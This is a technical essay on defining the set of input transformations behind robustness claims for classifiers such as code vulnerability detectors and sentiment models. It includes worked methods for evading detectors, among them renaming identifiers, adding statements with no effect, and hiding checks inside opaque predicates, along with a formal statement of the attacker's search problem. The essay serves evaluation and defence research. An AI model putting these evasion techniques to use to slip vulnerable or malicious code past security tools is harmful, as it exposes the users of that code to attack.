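# Specifying the transformation space behind robustness claims about AI classifiers

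## What a robustness claim says and which inputs it covers

A classifier is a program, usually a trained neural network, that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a vulnerability detector takes the source code of a single C function and returns "vulnerable" or "safe", where "vulnerable" means that the function contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. A sentiment classifier takes a text such as a film review and returns "positive" or "negative". Each input has a correct label, and the classifier's accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it returns that label.

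People often rewrite code and text in ways that don't change the correct label. For example, a programmer might rename the variable `n` to `count`, or a reviewer might write "movie" instead of "film". A rule for making such a change is a transformation, and applying one or more transformations to an input produces a variant of it. Renaming a variable in a vulnerable function leaves the function vulnerable, so a detector that marked the original as vulnerable should mark the variant as vulnerable too. Roughly, a classifier is robust if its answers stay correct under such transformations, though most of the difficulty is in specifying which transformations count.

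The code example needs a caveat, because a function's correct label depends on the program that contains it, and a variant inherits that label only if the rest of the program doesn't change. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% of them set the task up as in the example, one function at a time. Yet in the most popular datasets, more than 90% of functions cannot be labeled correctly without looking at the code that calls them. For example, a function that divides by one of its own arguments is vulnerable if some caller can pass zero and crash the program, but not if every caller checks for zero first.

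### The claim as a formula

Write $f$ for the classifier, $T$ for the test set, $y(x)$ for the correct label of $x$, and $S(x)$ for the set of variants of $x$ that the claim covers, with $x$ itself among them. The claim is then

$$\forall x \in T,\ \ \forall z \in S(x): \quad f(z) = y(x).$$

For every test input and every variant of it in $S(x)$, the classifier gives the variant the correct label of the original. Hardly any real classifier manages this for the whole test set, so evaluators report the share of test inputs for which it holds. This is the worst-case accuracy over $S$:

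$$A_S(f) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\ \min_{z \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(z) = y(x)].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the classifier's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Taking the minimum means that an input counts as an error if the classifier gets even one of its variants wrong.

Some papers define $S$ completely. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) starts from an embedding, which maps each word to a point in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. The permitted substitutes for a word are its $k$ nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, and $S(x)$ contains every sentence made by replacing any number of words with their substitutes. The sentences in this set can be counted, whether or not it models English well. A twenty-word review with five substitutes per word has $6^{20}$ variants, about 3.7 quadrillion.

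*LLMxCPG* (2025), a paper on a vulnerability detector built around a language model, defines robustness as the ability to "maintain consistent performance" when the code undergoes semantics-preserving transformations, which do not change what the program does. The definition is reasonable, but it does not specify $S$, so a reader has to infer the set from the transformations used in the experiment.

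Definitions also differ in what they compare the prediction with. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) requires the prediction to stay the same, $f(z) = f(x)$, whereas the formula above requires it to be correct, $f(z) = y(x)$. A detector that marks every function as safe always meets Zhao's requirement, but it is useless because it never flags an unsafe function.

### Three claims under one word

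Even with $S$ fixed, "robust" can mean at least three things. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to check completely. A sentiment classifier classifies the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." correctly. If the sentence can contain up to three typos, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard, there are 2,951 variants to consider.

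An evaluator could run the classifier on all 2,951 variants and find every answer correct, which supports the all-variants claim in the formula. The evaluator could instead draw variants at random and report the share of correct answers, which supports an average claim. Or the evaluator could run an attack, a procedure that searches for the variant most likely to change the answer, and report that it found no variant that changed it, which supports a search claim.

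The all-variants claim implies both the average claim and the search claim. If every variant in $S(x)$ gets the right label, every random draw will be right and no search inside $S(x)$ can find a failure. A high average does not imply the all-variants claim, since three wrong variants out of 2,951 make that claim false but leave the average at 99.9%. An average of exactly 100% would imply it, provided every variant has some chance of being drawn, but no sample short of the whole set can establish that average. An unsuccessful search does not imply it either. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that an attack that runs out of steps without success gives the evaluator no information about whether a failure exists. The average and search claims also do not imply each other, since a poor search can miss failures that random draws would find, and a good one can find failures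 that random draws almost never would.

Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on $A_S$, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-tested published defences for image classifiers with stronger attacks over the same permitted changes. One defence fell from 75% accuracy to under 10%, and another from 75% to zero, because the earlier attacks had missed many of the failures. A lower bound requires a proof that covers all of $S(x)$. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports both kinds of bound for text classifiers under synonym substitution. Its attack leaves an ordinarily trained model at about 50% accuracy on 100 documents, which means that $A_S$ on those documents is about 50% or less.

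The average claim has a different weakness, because it needs a rule for drawing variants as well as the set $S$. Suppose a function has two thousand renamings and two ways of rewriting its loop. Drawing uniformly from all the variants tests almost only renaming. Picking the type of transformation first, with equal probability, and then a variant of that type gives the loop rewrites half the weight. The two averages are over the same set but can differ a lot.

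A related habit is to report the average change in score. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) credits UniXCoder with strong robustness because its score dropped by an average of 0.1% after semantics-preserving transformations. Variants that the model newly gets right cancel out variants that it newly gets wrong, so the average drop can be near zero even when a fair number of individual predictions change. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers that decide whether two pieces of code do the same job could keep similar overall scores while the pairs they got right changed.

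Zhao argues that averages are the more practical measure where nobody is trying to cause a failure, and that seems right for a sentiment classifier summarising ordinary reviews. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also reports an average, though for language models answering questions rather than for a classifier. It compares accuracy on the original wording with average accuracy over paraphrases. For a vulnerability detector that stands between an attacker and a code base, the average is mostly irrelevant, because the attacker needs only one variant that works and can choose which one to submit.

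### What happens when the set grows

Suppose a detector faces 100 test functions and three sets of variants, each containing everything in the set before it.

| Set | Permitted changes | Functions with every variant right | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | spacing and comments | 95 | 95% |
| $S_2$ | the same, plus renaming of local variables | 80 | 80% |
| $S_3$ | the same, plus reordering of independent statements | 40 | 40% |

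The detector misclassifies five functions before any transformation. Renaming makes it misclassify another 15, and reordering another 40. The detector is the same in every row, and it can accurately be called "95% robust", "80% robust" or "40% robust", depending on which transformations the claim covers.

Enlarging the set of inputs a claim covers can never raise $A_S(f)$. If $S(x) \subseteq S'(x)$ for every $x$, then $A_{S'}(f) \le A_S(f)$, because the minimum over $S'(x)$ includes everything in $S(x)$. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) measure the share of a detector's correct detections that survive every one of five kinds of edit, and note that this share cannot rise as more kinds are added. For five of their six detectors, roughly one detection in eight or fewer survived all five kinds, while for the sixth a little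 over half did.

Average accuracy can rise when the transformation space grows. Let $S_2$ contain 100 variants of some function, of which the detector gets 10 wrong, and let $S_3$ add 900 more that it gets right. The average for that function rises from 90% to 99%, but the attacker can still use the same 10 variants.

The same toy detector shows how much the three claims can differ on one set. Suppose each function has 1,000 variants in $S_3$, the five hopeless functions fail on all of them, and the other 55 that fail do so on just 10 variants each. That makes 5,550 wrong answers out of 100,000, an average accuracy of 94.45%. An evaluator who tries 20 random variants per function has about an 18% chance of finding a failure in each of the 55. The evaluator will find failures in about ten of them and report an accuracy of about 85%, while the worst-case accuracy is 40%.

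A classifier cannot be more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, because that attacker could always copy the weaker one. When a paper reports higher robustness against the more powerful attacker, its search for successful attacks is at fault. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this hardness inversion in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

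A result over $S$ therefore gives no lower bound on accuracy outside $S$. If we know only that the detector scores 80% over $S_2$, its score over $S_3$ could be anything from zero to 80%. Training a classifier to withstand one set of rewrites may not make it robust to others. Risse and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which vulnerability detectors trained on transformed code overfit to the specific transformations used.

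### Where the set came from

The notation comes from research on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave each image a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations that "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary", and trained networks to perform well under the worst perturbation in that set. They defined $\mathcal{S}$ as a small ball of pixel changes, in which the brightness of every pixel may shift by up to a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. They left richer notions of visual similarity for later work. The ball was easy to specify and made results comparable, and many later papers adopted it.

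Gilmer and colleagues asked what security problem papers were modeling when they gave an attacker a random image and allowed changes only within a small ball around it. They counted well over fifty papers that used these rules, but could not find a real system where an attacker would have to follow them. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate the cropping. Gilmer and colleagues proposed that papers specify what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the system, who moves first, and which inputs the attacker can produce. They divided the possible limits on inputs into five kinds: changes no human could notice, changes that preserve the content, inputs that only have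 to look unsuspicious, inputs that must carry some payload, and inputs with no constraint at all.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested inputs outside the ball. They used the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept over 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks its makers tried within the ball. When Gilmer and colleagues changed background pixels freely, leaving the digit clearly legible, the classifier's accuracy was 0%.

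Their argument also applies to the formula for code and text, because $S(x)$ always starts from some $x$ in the test set $T$. Someone writing malicious code has no reason to start from a function that an evaluator sampled. If they can write a new function with the same flaw, the relevant inputs include some that are not variants of anything in $T$.

Robustness within the ball is still necessary, because a classifier that fails on invisible changes also fails on any larger set that includes them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Position* and add that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved. They think the situation is worse for general-purpose language models, where any input might elicit a harmful response and, unlike with classifiers, there is no original $x$ around which to define the set.

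### Two ways for a declared set to be wrong

The transformation space $S^*(x)$ is the set of all variants of an input $x$ that should receive the same label as $x$. Which variants belong in it depends on what has to stay the same, and that is itself a choice. An evaluator tries to capture $S^*(x)$ by writing down and testing a declared set $S(x)$. The declared set is sound if everything in it belongs to $S^*(x)$, and complete if it contains all of $S^*(x)$.

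A transformation set is unsound if it includes a variant whose correct label differs from the original's. A thesaurus may offer "strange" for "funny", which turns "a funny film" into "a strange film", and that is no longer clearly praise. In code, renaming `n` to `count` can change what a function does if it already has a variable called `count`. A classifier evaluated on an unsound set scores worse on such variants if it correctly changes its prediction than if it keeps the original one.

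*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined a model with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change within a certain pixel ball could alter its correct answer. The researchers made images by hand that stayed inside that ball but that people read as a different digit. The model agreed with people on 12% of those images. The proof was correct, but the ball included changes that turned one digit into another, such as a 3 into a 5, so the model kept its original answer when it should have changed it.

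Shrinking the ball does not solve the problem. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit. Shifting the original one pixel sideways keeps the digit the same but changes so many pixels that the shifted copy is often further away than $\varepsilon^*$. When it is, no radius can include the shifted copy while excluding every different digit, because any radius of $\varepsilon^*$ or more lets in a wrong digit. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

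A failure of completeness is harder to notice because the missing variants never appear. The synonym set of Bouri and colleagues replaces words one for one, so every variant has as many words as the original, and "I did not enjoy it" can never become "it left me cold and I want my money back". Xu and colleagues use 51 code transformations and explicitly exclude four kinds of change: changing a function's interface, restructuring across functions, swapping one library call for another, and using a different algorithm. For programs, there is a proof that no such list of transformations can be certified as complete.

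The two faults push the reported figure in opposite directions. Because $A_S$ can only fall as $S$ grows,

$$S \subseteq S^* \ \Rightarrow\ A_S(f) \ge A_{S^*}(f), \qquad S \supseteq S^* \ \Rightarrow\ A_S(f) \le A_{S^*}(f).$$

A sound set with gaps gives a robustness figure that is either correct or too high. If the set is complete but includes some invalid variants, the figure is either correct or too low. Most synonym lists probably have both faults, and a figure from such a set is neither an upper nor a lower bound on true robustness.

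Some researchers learn the set from data instead of writing it down by hand. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) notes that the true set may be hard to describe mathematically even where examples of it are easy to collect, and fits a generator to pairs of originals and variants. The generator's outputs then serve as $S(x)$. The soundness and completeness of $S(x)$ depend on which pairs were collected and how well the generator fits them.

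## Which kind of sameness must be preserved

An evaluator must decide when two inputs count as the same before specifying any part of a transformation space. This decision is a relation, a rule that takes two inputs $x$ and $z$ and returns yes or no. People who test classifiers use at least four such relations but often write as if there were only one.

### Four relations

For programs, the strictest of the four is observational equivalence. Two programs $P$ and $Q$ are observationally equivalent if they produce the same outputs and the same effects, such as files written or messages sent, on every possible input:

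$$P \approx Q \iff \forall i:\ \mathrm{obs}(P,i) = \mathrm{obs}(Q,i).$$

Here $\mathrm{obs}(P,i)$ is whatever an observer can see when $P$ runs on input $i$. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) leaves the choice of what that includes to whoever designs the attack. An attacker disguising a malicious program may only need it to produce the same output, or may also need it to execute the same trace of instructions so that a runtime monitor detects nothing new.

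No algorithm can decide observational equivalence for every pair of programs, so Pierazzi and colleagues instead count two programs as the same, relative to a test suite, if they behave alike on every test in it. This relation is looser than observational equivalence. For example, a function that sorts any list and one that sorts only lists shorter than a thousand items count as the same if every list tested is shorter than that. Adding tests tightens the relation, but no finite suite covers every list. How far agreement on tests is evidence of full equivalence is a separate question, but as a definition it has the advantage that anyone can check it.

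Text has no outputs to compare, so the nearest thing to equivalence is that each of two texts follows from the other, which readers have to judge. Texts that meet this standard can still differ in ways that matter to a classifier. "He died" and "he kicked the bucket" report the same event, but a classifier of formality should treat them differently. Many evaluations require only that texts be "close enough in meaning", which isn't strictly an equivalence because small differences add up over repeated synonym changes.

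The fourth relation is sameness of the correct label, $y(x) = y(z)$. It is much coarser than the others. For a sentiment classifier, it divides all reviews into two groups, positive and negative, so a rave about a musical counts as the same as a rave about a documentary.

### Where meaning and label come apart

*Impact of Code Transformation on Detection of Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2024) states a common assumption in work on vulnerability detection, that a semantics-preserving change does not affect whether code is vulnerable. This is true of most everyday rewrites, but whether it holds in general depends on the task and on what the observer can see.

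In authorship attribution, for example, a classifier can learn to tell who wrote a piece of code from the programmer's habits, such as how they name variables and lay out loops. Renaming every variable leaves the program's behaviour unchanged but removes some of this evidence. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, give an example in which three rewrites are enough to make a classifier name the wrong person. One turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, one swaps the printing command for a different one, and one replaces 1 and 0 with `true` and `false`.

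Requiring an authorship classifier to ignore every behaviour-preserving change makes no sense. Suppose two contestants in a programming contest submit correct solutions that are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input. A classifier that ignored every behaviour-preserving change would have to attribute both programs to the same contestant, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

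Wang and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which a program's true label stays the same but its most likely label changes. Some file-compression tools look just like ransomware to a detector that only inspects the file, since both encode a user's documents. If the makers of compression tools agreed to add a meaningless pattern to their code, the pattern wouldn't change what their programs do, but until ransomware authors copied it, it would be good evidence that a program was harmless.

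A rewrite can also change a sentence's meaning without changing its label. Replacing the title in "*Paddington 2* is a delight" with *Heat* changes which film the sentence is about but not its sentiment, so a set limited to meaning-preserving rewrites leaves out a variant that a sentiment classifier ought to handle. This substitution needs an applicability condition, though, because "it's no *Citizen Kane*" is a mild complaint, while "it's no *Cats*" is closer to praise. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives a similar case for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Changing "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" to say that the weather is bad reverses part of the meaning. The sentence still supports the conclusion that we should do something outdoors, so the label stays the same.

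For vulnerability detection, a semantics-preserving transformation can change the correct label if $\mathrm{obs}$ leaves out something an attacker can measure. Consider two functions that check a password. One compares the guess with the password character by character and stops at the first mismatch. The other always compares every character. They return the same answers, but the first takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right, so an attacker who can measure the time can recover the password one character at a time. If $\mathrm{obs}$ covers only outputs, replacing the second function with the first is semantics-preserving, even though it turns a safe function into a vulnerable one.

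### Keeping the flaw in a vulnerable function

C code raises a harder version of this problem. Here is a function meant to store a character in an array of `n` bytes:

```c
void put(char *buf, size_t n, size_t i, char c) {
    if (i > n) return;      /* should be i >= n */
    buf[i] = c;
}
```

The valid positions run from 0 to `n` − 1, so when `i` equals `n` the function writes one byte past the end of the array. Assume that some caller lets an attacker choose `i`, which makes the function vulnerable. Such a write is called undefined behaviour because the C standard places no requirements on what the program does afterwards. It may crash, corrupt other data or seem to work. The standard therefore defines no semantics to preserve when `i` equals `n`, which is the input that makes the function vulnerable.

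Compilers promise to preserve a program's behaviour only on inputs where that behaviour is defined. If an evaluator adopts the same rule, even the security patch qualifies as a semantics-preserving transformation, because changing `>` to `>=` alters the function only when `i` equals `n`, where the original's behaviour was undefined. Reversing the patch doesn't qualify, because the patched function is defined to return when `i` equals `n`.

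The remedy is to make the flaw part of the observed behaviour. Let $\mathrm{obs}(P,i)$ be the output of program $P$ on input $i$ if its behaviour is defined, and otherwise a record of the violation, such as "write past the end of an array". Renaming `buf` then preserves $\mathrm{obs}$ on every input, but the patch doesn't. This definition is fairly strict, since a rewrite that kept the flaw but changed which inputs trigger it would not preserve $\mathrm{obs}$, even though the function would still be vulnerable.

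A weaker requirement is that one known attack still works. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) use a version of this requirement to test language-model agents that search whole code bases for vulnerabilities, rather than classifiers. They keep a rewrite only if the code still passes its tests and an input known to trigger the original vulnerability still triggers it. This check is easy to run and directly tests whether vulnerable code is still vulnerable. There is no equivalent check for safe code, because no single input can show that a function has no flaws.

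### A complete list would already solve the task

A sound and complete list of label-preserving transformations would contain the solution to the classification task. This is a problem for an evaluator who responds to these complications by setting semantics aside and trying to specify such a list directly.

To see why, we can represent every possible input as a point in a graph and join two points with a line whenever a single transformation on the list turns one into the other. Wang and colleagues use this kind of graph to analyse robustness. If the list is sound, every line joins two inputs with the same label, so no chain of lines links inputs with different labels. If the list is also complete, composing transformations can turn any input into any other input with the same label. Inputs are then connected exactly when they share a label. For sentiment, the graph has two connected groups,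 one containing every positive review and the other every negative one.

Now suppose we have one review known to be positive and one known to be negative. We can classify a new review by applying the listed transformations to both known reviews, in longer and longer sequences, until one of them yields the new review. This must happen eventually, because the new review belongs to one of the two groups. Its correct label is that of the known review that yielded it. This method needs only two labeled examples and no training.

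This procedure would be far too slow in practice, because the number of variants grows very quickly with the length of the sequence, but the argument doesn't depend on speed. To write the list and know that it was sound and complete, someone would have to specify everything that separates a positive review from a negative one, and people train classifiers because nobody can do that.

The graph also shows how much damage one bad rule can do. A classifier that no sequence of transformations can sway must give a single answer to each connected group $C$. On inputs drawn from the task's distribution, the best accuracy it can reach is therefore

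$$\sum_{C} \max_{l}\ \Pr[x \in C,\ y(x) = l],$$

which means that in each group it gets the most common label right and all the others wrong. With a complete list for a task split evenly between two labels, this comes to 100%. Add a single transformation that turns one positive review into a negative one, and the two groups merge. The best possible accuracy drops to 50%. If the list had gaps, the graph would have many small groups and the same mistake would spoil only the two it joined. So an incomplete list has one advantage, which is that its errors stay local.

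### The same result for distances

Tramèr and colleagues proved the corresponding result for claims that use a distance, such as the pixel ball, in place of a list. They call a distance $d$ aligned with the correct labels if every input that shares a label with $x$ is closer to $x$ than every input that doesn't:

$$y(x_1) = y(x)\ \text{ and }\ y(x_2) \neq y(x)\ \Rightarrow\ d(x,x_1) < d(x,x_2).$$

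To prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, they turn each into the other.

Given an aligned distance, we can classify a new input $x$ by keeping one labeled example from each class and measuring the distance from $x$ to each of them. Exactly one example shares the label of $x$, and by definition it is the closest, so the label of the nearest example is always correct. For sentiment, classifying a review takes two distance measurements. Conversely, given a perfect classifier $f$, let $d(x,z)$ be 0 if $f(x) = f(z)$ and 1 otherwise. Inputs with the same label are then at distance 0 and all others are at distance 1, so $d$ is aligned.

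Alignment is a demanding requirement for a distance. An aligned distance would have to put the rave about the musical closer to the rave about eels than to a copy of the musical review with "wonderful" changed to "dreadful". An unaligned distance can still give a sound set if the radius is small enough, but the set will leave out a great deal.

### Classifiers that ignore real changes

Training a classifier on a set whose radius is too large can teach it to ignore differences that matter. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance.

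The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because in 2020 it was the only image task on which anyone had made networks strongly robust. To alter an image of an 8, for example, a program slightly rotated, shifted and resized images of other digits and searched for one that closely matched the 8. It then moved each pixel of the 8 towards that image as far as the permitted change allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled a mixture of original and altered digits, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%.

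The robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on the successful alterations. When the attack changed a small number of pixels by any amount, the ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the images, and five robust networks agreed on between 27% and 58%. When the attack changed every pixel by up to 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33%, and the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained to withstand that amount of change, agreed on none. Only about a fifth of the 100 images at the 0.3 limit clearly changed how people read them, so these percentages rest on small numbers. But when the researchers trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, the networks that could withstand more change also agreed with people less often.

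A normal evaluation can miss all this. On the program's 100 images at the 0.4 limit, the model with a proof of robustness gave the original label 96% of the time, but its accuracy was 63% when measured against the labels that people gave the altered images. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so images halfway between a 3 and a 5 hardly ever appear in the test set, and a network isn't penalized for getting them wrong.

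Later work on photographs found the same fault in a more widely used set. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and its standard robustness test lets every pixel value shift by up to 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that scored 73.7% on this test, a record at the time. Three members of the team and the model GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that the image no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same class, which was not the original one. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.5%. The three human raters were a small sample and came from the team that built the network,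 but their labels imply that a network could score 100% only by giving some images their original label, such as "horse", when people confidently call them something else.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the mismatch across all possible images, not only near test images. For each class, they estimated the number of independent directions of variation among the images that a network assigns to it with over 90% confidence. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas real photographs of a class vary in roughly 20. Most of the images the network confidently classifies as cats look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions, though even the best had far too many. This doesn't contradict the MNIST result, because robust training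 can make a network reject more noise and still make it ignore a small change that turns a 3 into a 5.

Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off directly for text. They trained language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, randomly replacing words with synonyms so that the models would learn to ignore such changes. They then attacked the models by swapping in synonyms to make the answer change when it shouldn't, and by swapping one word for its antonym to keep the answer the same when it should change. For the model RoBERTa, the training cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 31% to 10% but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 67%. As the weather example shows, an antonym doesn't always change the right answer, so some of the antonym attacks counted as successes did not produce real errors. A gentler training method cut the success rate of synonym attacks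 to 20% and left that of antonym attacks almost unchanged at 57%, so the size of the trade-off depends on how aggressive the training is. Training on both kinds of change at once lowered the success rate of antonym attacks to 33%, but synonym attacks then succeeded 28% of the time.

Vulnerability detectors can similarly fail to recognize patches, though nobody has shown that robustness training causes this. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. It flagged 97% of vulnerable functions and 94% of the patched versions, so it barely distinguished a flaw from its repair. It wrongly flagged only 23% of unrelated safe functions. Noisy labels in the underlying datasets account for some of the errors, but hardly for the 71-point gap between patched and unrelated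 safe functions. The models in the study also lost accuracy when the researchers renamed identifiers or added dead code. A detector can therefore be too sensitive to harmless edits and not sensitive enough to important ones.

*TREAT* (2025), a framework for evaluating language models on code, likewise found that even top models did markedly worse when they had to tell a patched function from its vulnerable original. *PatchCon* (2026) uses such pairs to train a detector. It treats the patched version as an especially important counterexample to the vulnerable one, and checks whether the detector scores the vulnerable version higher.

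### Why semantics is still the usual choice

Even if a full account of label-preserving changes would solve the task, a partial account is still useful because it can be much easier to justify. The main way to get one is to use changes that preserve semantics. A programmer can tell that renaming a local variable to an unused name doesn't change a C function's behaviour just by checking where the names are used, without knowing whether the function is vulnerable. Even the MNIST attack depended on this kind of knowledge, since Tramèr and colleagues assumed in advance that rotating a digit by up to 20 degrees doesn't change which digit it is, and then confirmed with people that the resulting images were valid.

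The reply works only if the label is determined by what the rewrite preserves. That is, some function $g$ must satisfy $y(x) = g(\mathrm{obs}(x))$, where $\mathrm{obs}(x)$ is everything the observer could see of $x$'s behaviour on any input. Two programs with the same observations then have the same label, even if nobody can compute $g$. Authorship fails this condition no matter how much of the program's behaviour $\mathrm{obs}$ records. Vulnerability can meet it, at least when the surrounding program is held fixed, if $\mathrm{obs}$ records memory violations and, where secrets are involved, running time.

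Semantics-preserving transformations give less coverage. In the graph, they break each label's single large group into a huge number of small ones, at best one for every distinct behaviour. No sequence of them leads from one vulnerable function to another that does a different job, or from a review of *Paddington 2* to a review of *Heat*. A classifier that answers consistently within every small group still has to get each group's label right, and the transformations don't help with that.

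## Specifying transformations of code

An evaluator who decides to preserve semantics still has to say which edits to make. In their research on disguising malicious Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to specify four things: the edits the attacker can make, the behaviour those edits must preserve, how the result must look to a person, and which automatic clean-up steps it must survive. An evaluator can use the same four parts to define a declared set.

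### The four parts

The function `put`, which writes one byte past the end of its array when `i` equals `n`, shows what each part involves. Here is a variant with the same flaw:

```c
void put(char *dst, size_t len, size_t pos, char ch) {
    if (len < pos) return;
    *(dst + pos) = ch;
}
```

The available transformations are the edits that a tool can apply automatically. This variant uses three: renaming parameters, swapping the two sides of a comparison, and writing an array access in pointer notation. Other common transformations insert statements that have no effect, or reorder statements that don't depend on each other. Some attackers have fewer options. In their own attack, Pierazzi and colleagues only added code to the malicious app, to avoid breaking the malicious part.

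The preserved semantics are whatever a suite of tests checks on both the original and the variant. For `put`, the tests need a tool that reports memory errors, and at least one test has to set `i` equal to `n`. Otherwise, a variant that fixed the flaw would pass.

A variant is plausible if a person inspecting it would take it for ordinary code. Checking this often requires human judges, such as developers answering a survey. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) instead checked its 11 transformations automatically, using cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a language model predicts the code. By this measure, the transformations didn't make the code less natural.

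The last part covers processing applied to the code before classification, such as stripping comments or removing dead code (code that can never run). Suppose an attacker adds a bounds check inside `if (0) { ... }` to make the code look safe. Any dead-code remover will delete the block. The block is harder to remove if the condition is `(n * (n + 1)) % 2 == 1`. This is never true, because one of any two consecutive integers is even, but a tool must establish that before it can delete the block. Security researchers call a condition an opaque predicate when the attacker knows its value but a program-analysis tool has difficulty determining it.

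Pierazzi and colleagues formally require preprocessing to leave the variant unchanged, which is stricter than an attacker needs. A formatter that adjusts spacing changes almost every variant, but if new variable names fooled the detector, they will still fool it after formatting.

Preprocessing can also remove the effect of an edit. Some detectors discard variable names before classification, so renaming variables cannot affect them. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026), which tested models that detect similar functions in compiled code, found that robustness depended heavily on the whole pipeline, including how it normalized the code. A robustness claim should therefore specify whether it covers the model alone or the whole pipeline from source file to label.

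Only the first two parts concern the correct label. A variant of `put` with absurd variable names is still vulnerable, so it belongs to the transformation space even if no reviewer would accept it. Plausibility and preprocessing restrict the space to variants that an attacker could use in practice, which can raise the worst-case accuracy but cannot lower it. An evaluator should include them only if the real system has a reviewer or preprocessor that does this filtering.

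### The attacker's search problem

Together, the four parts define a search problem. Let $q$ be a sequence of available transformations, $Q$ the set of all such sequences, and $q(x)$ the variant that $q$ produces from $x$. Let $m(z)$ be the detector's score for "vulnerable" minus its score for "safe", so that a negative value means the detector calls $z$ safe. An attacker with a vulnerable function $x$ wants to solve

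$$\min_{q \in Q}\ m(q(x))$$

subject to

$$\tau(q(x)) = \tau(x)\ \ \forall \tau \in \Upsilon, \qquad \pi(q(x)) = 1\ \ \forall \pi \in \Pi, \qquad a(q(x)) = q(x)\ \ \forall a \in \Lambda.$$

Here $\Upsilon$ contains the tests of behaviour, $\Pi$ the plausibility checks (1 means a pass) and $\Lambda$ the preprocessing steps. The attack succeeds if the minimum is below zero. The variants that satisfy all the constraints make up the declared set $S(x)$, so solving this problem exactly would settle whether the detector is robust at $x$.

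For images, an attacker can follow the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to lower the classifier's score. This doesn't work directly for code. A detector turns code into a list of numbers called features, and the gradient describes a change to those numbers, but there may be no program with the resulting features.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the code is possible only if an attack on the features is possible, meaning that some permitted change to the features makes the detector classify the program as safe. A defender who can prove that no such change exists has ruled out attacks on the code without considering individual programs, as long as the permitted changes include every feature change that rewriting the code can produce.

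A successful change to the features doesn't guarantee an attack, though. Suppose a crude detector counts symbols and would call `put` safe if it contained no square brackets. Writing `*(buf + i)` instead of `buf[i]` removes the brackets but adds an asterisk, a plus sign and a pair of parentheses, which could raise the score again. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unwanted changes side-effect features. An attack certainly exists if some permitted feature change fools the detector and the attacker can produce every permitted feature change with valid rewrites. This condition is stronger than necessary, since producing one successful change would be enough. It is realistic for images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently. With code, an attacker may have this freedom over only a few features, such as variable names, and can then limit the search to those.

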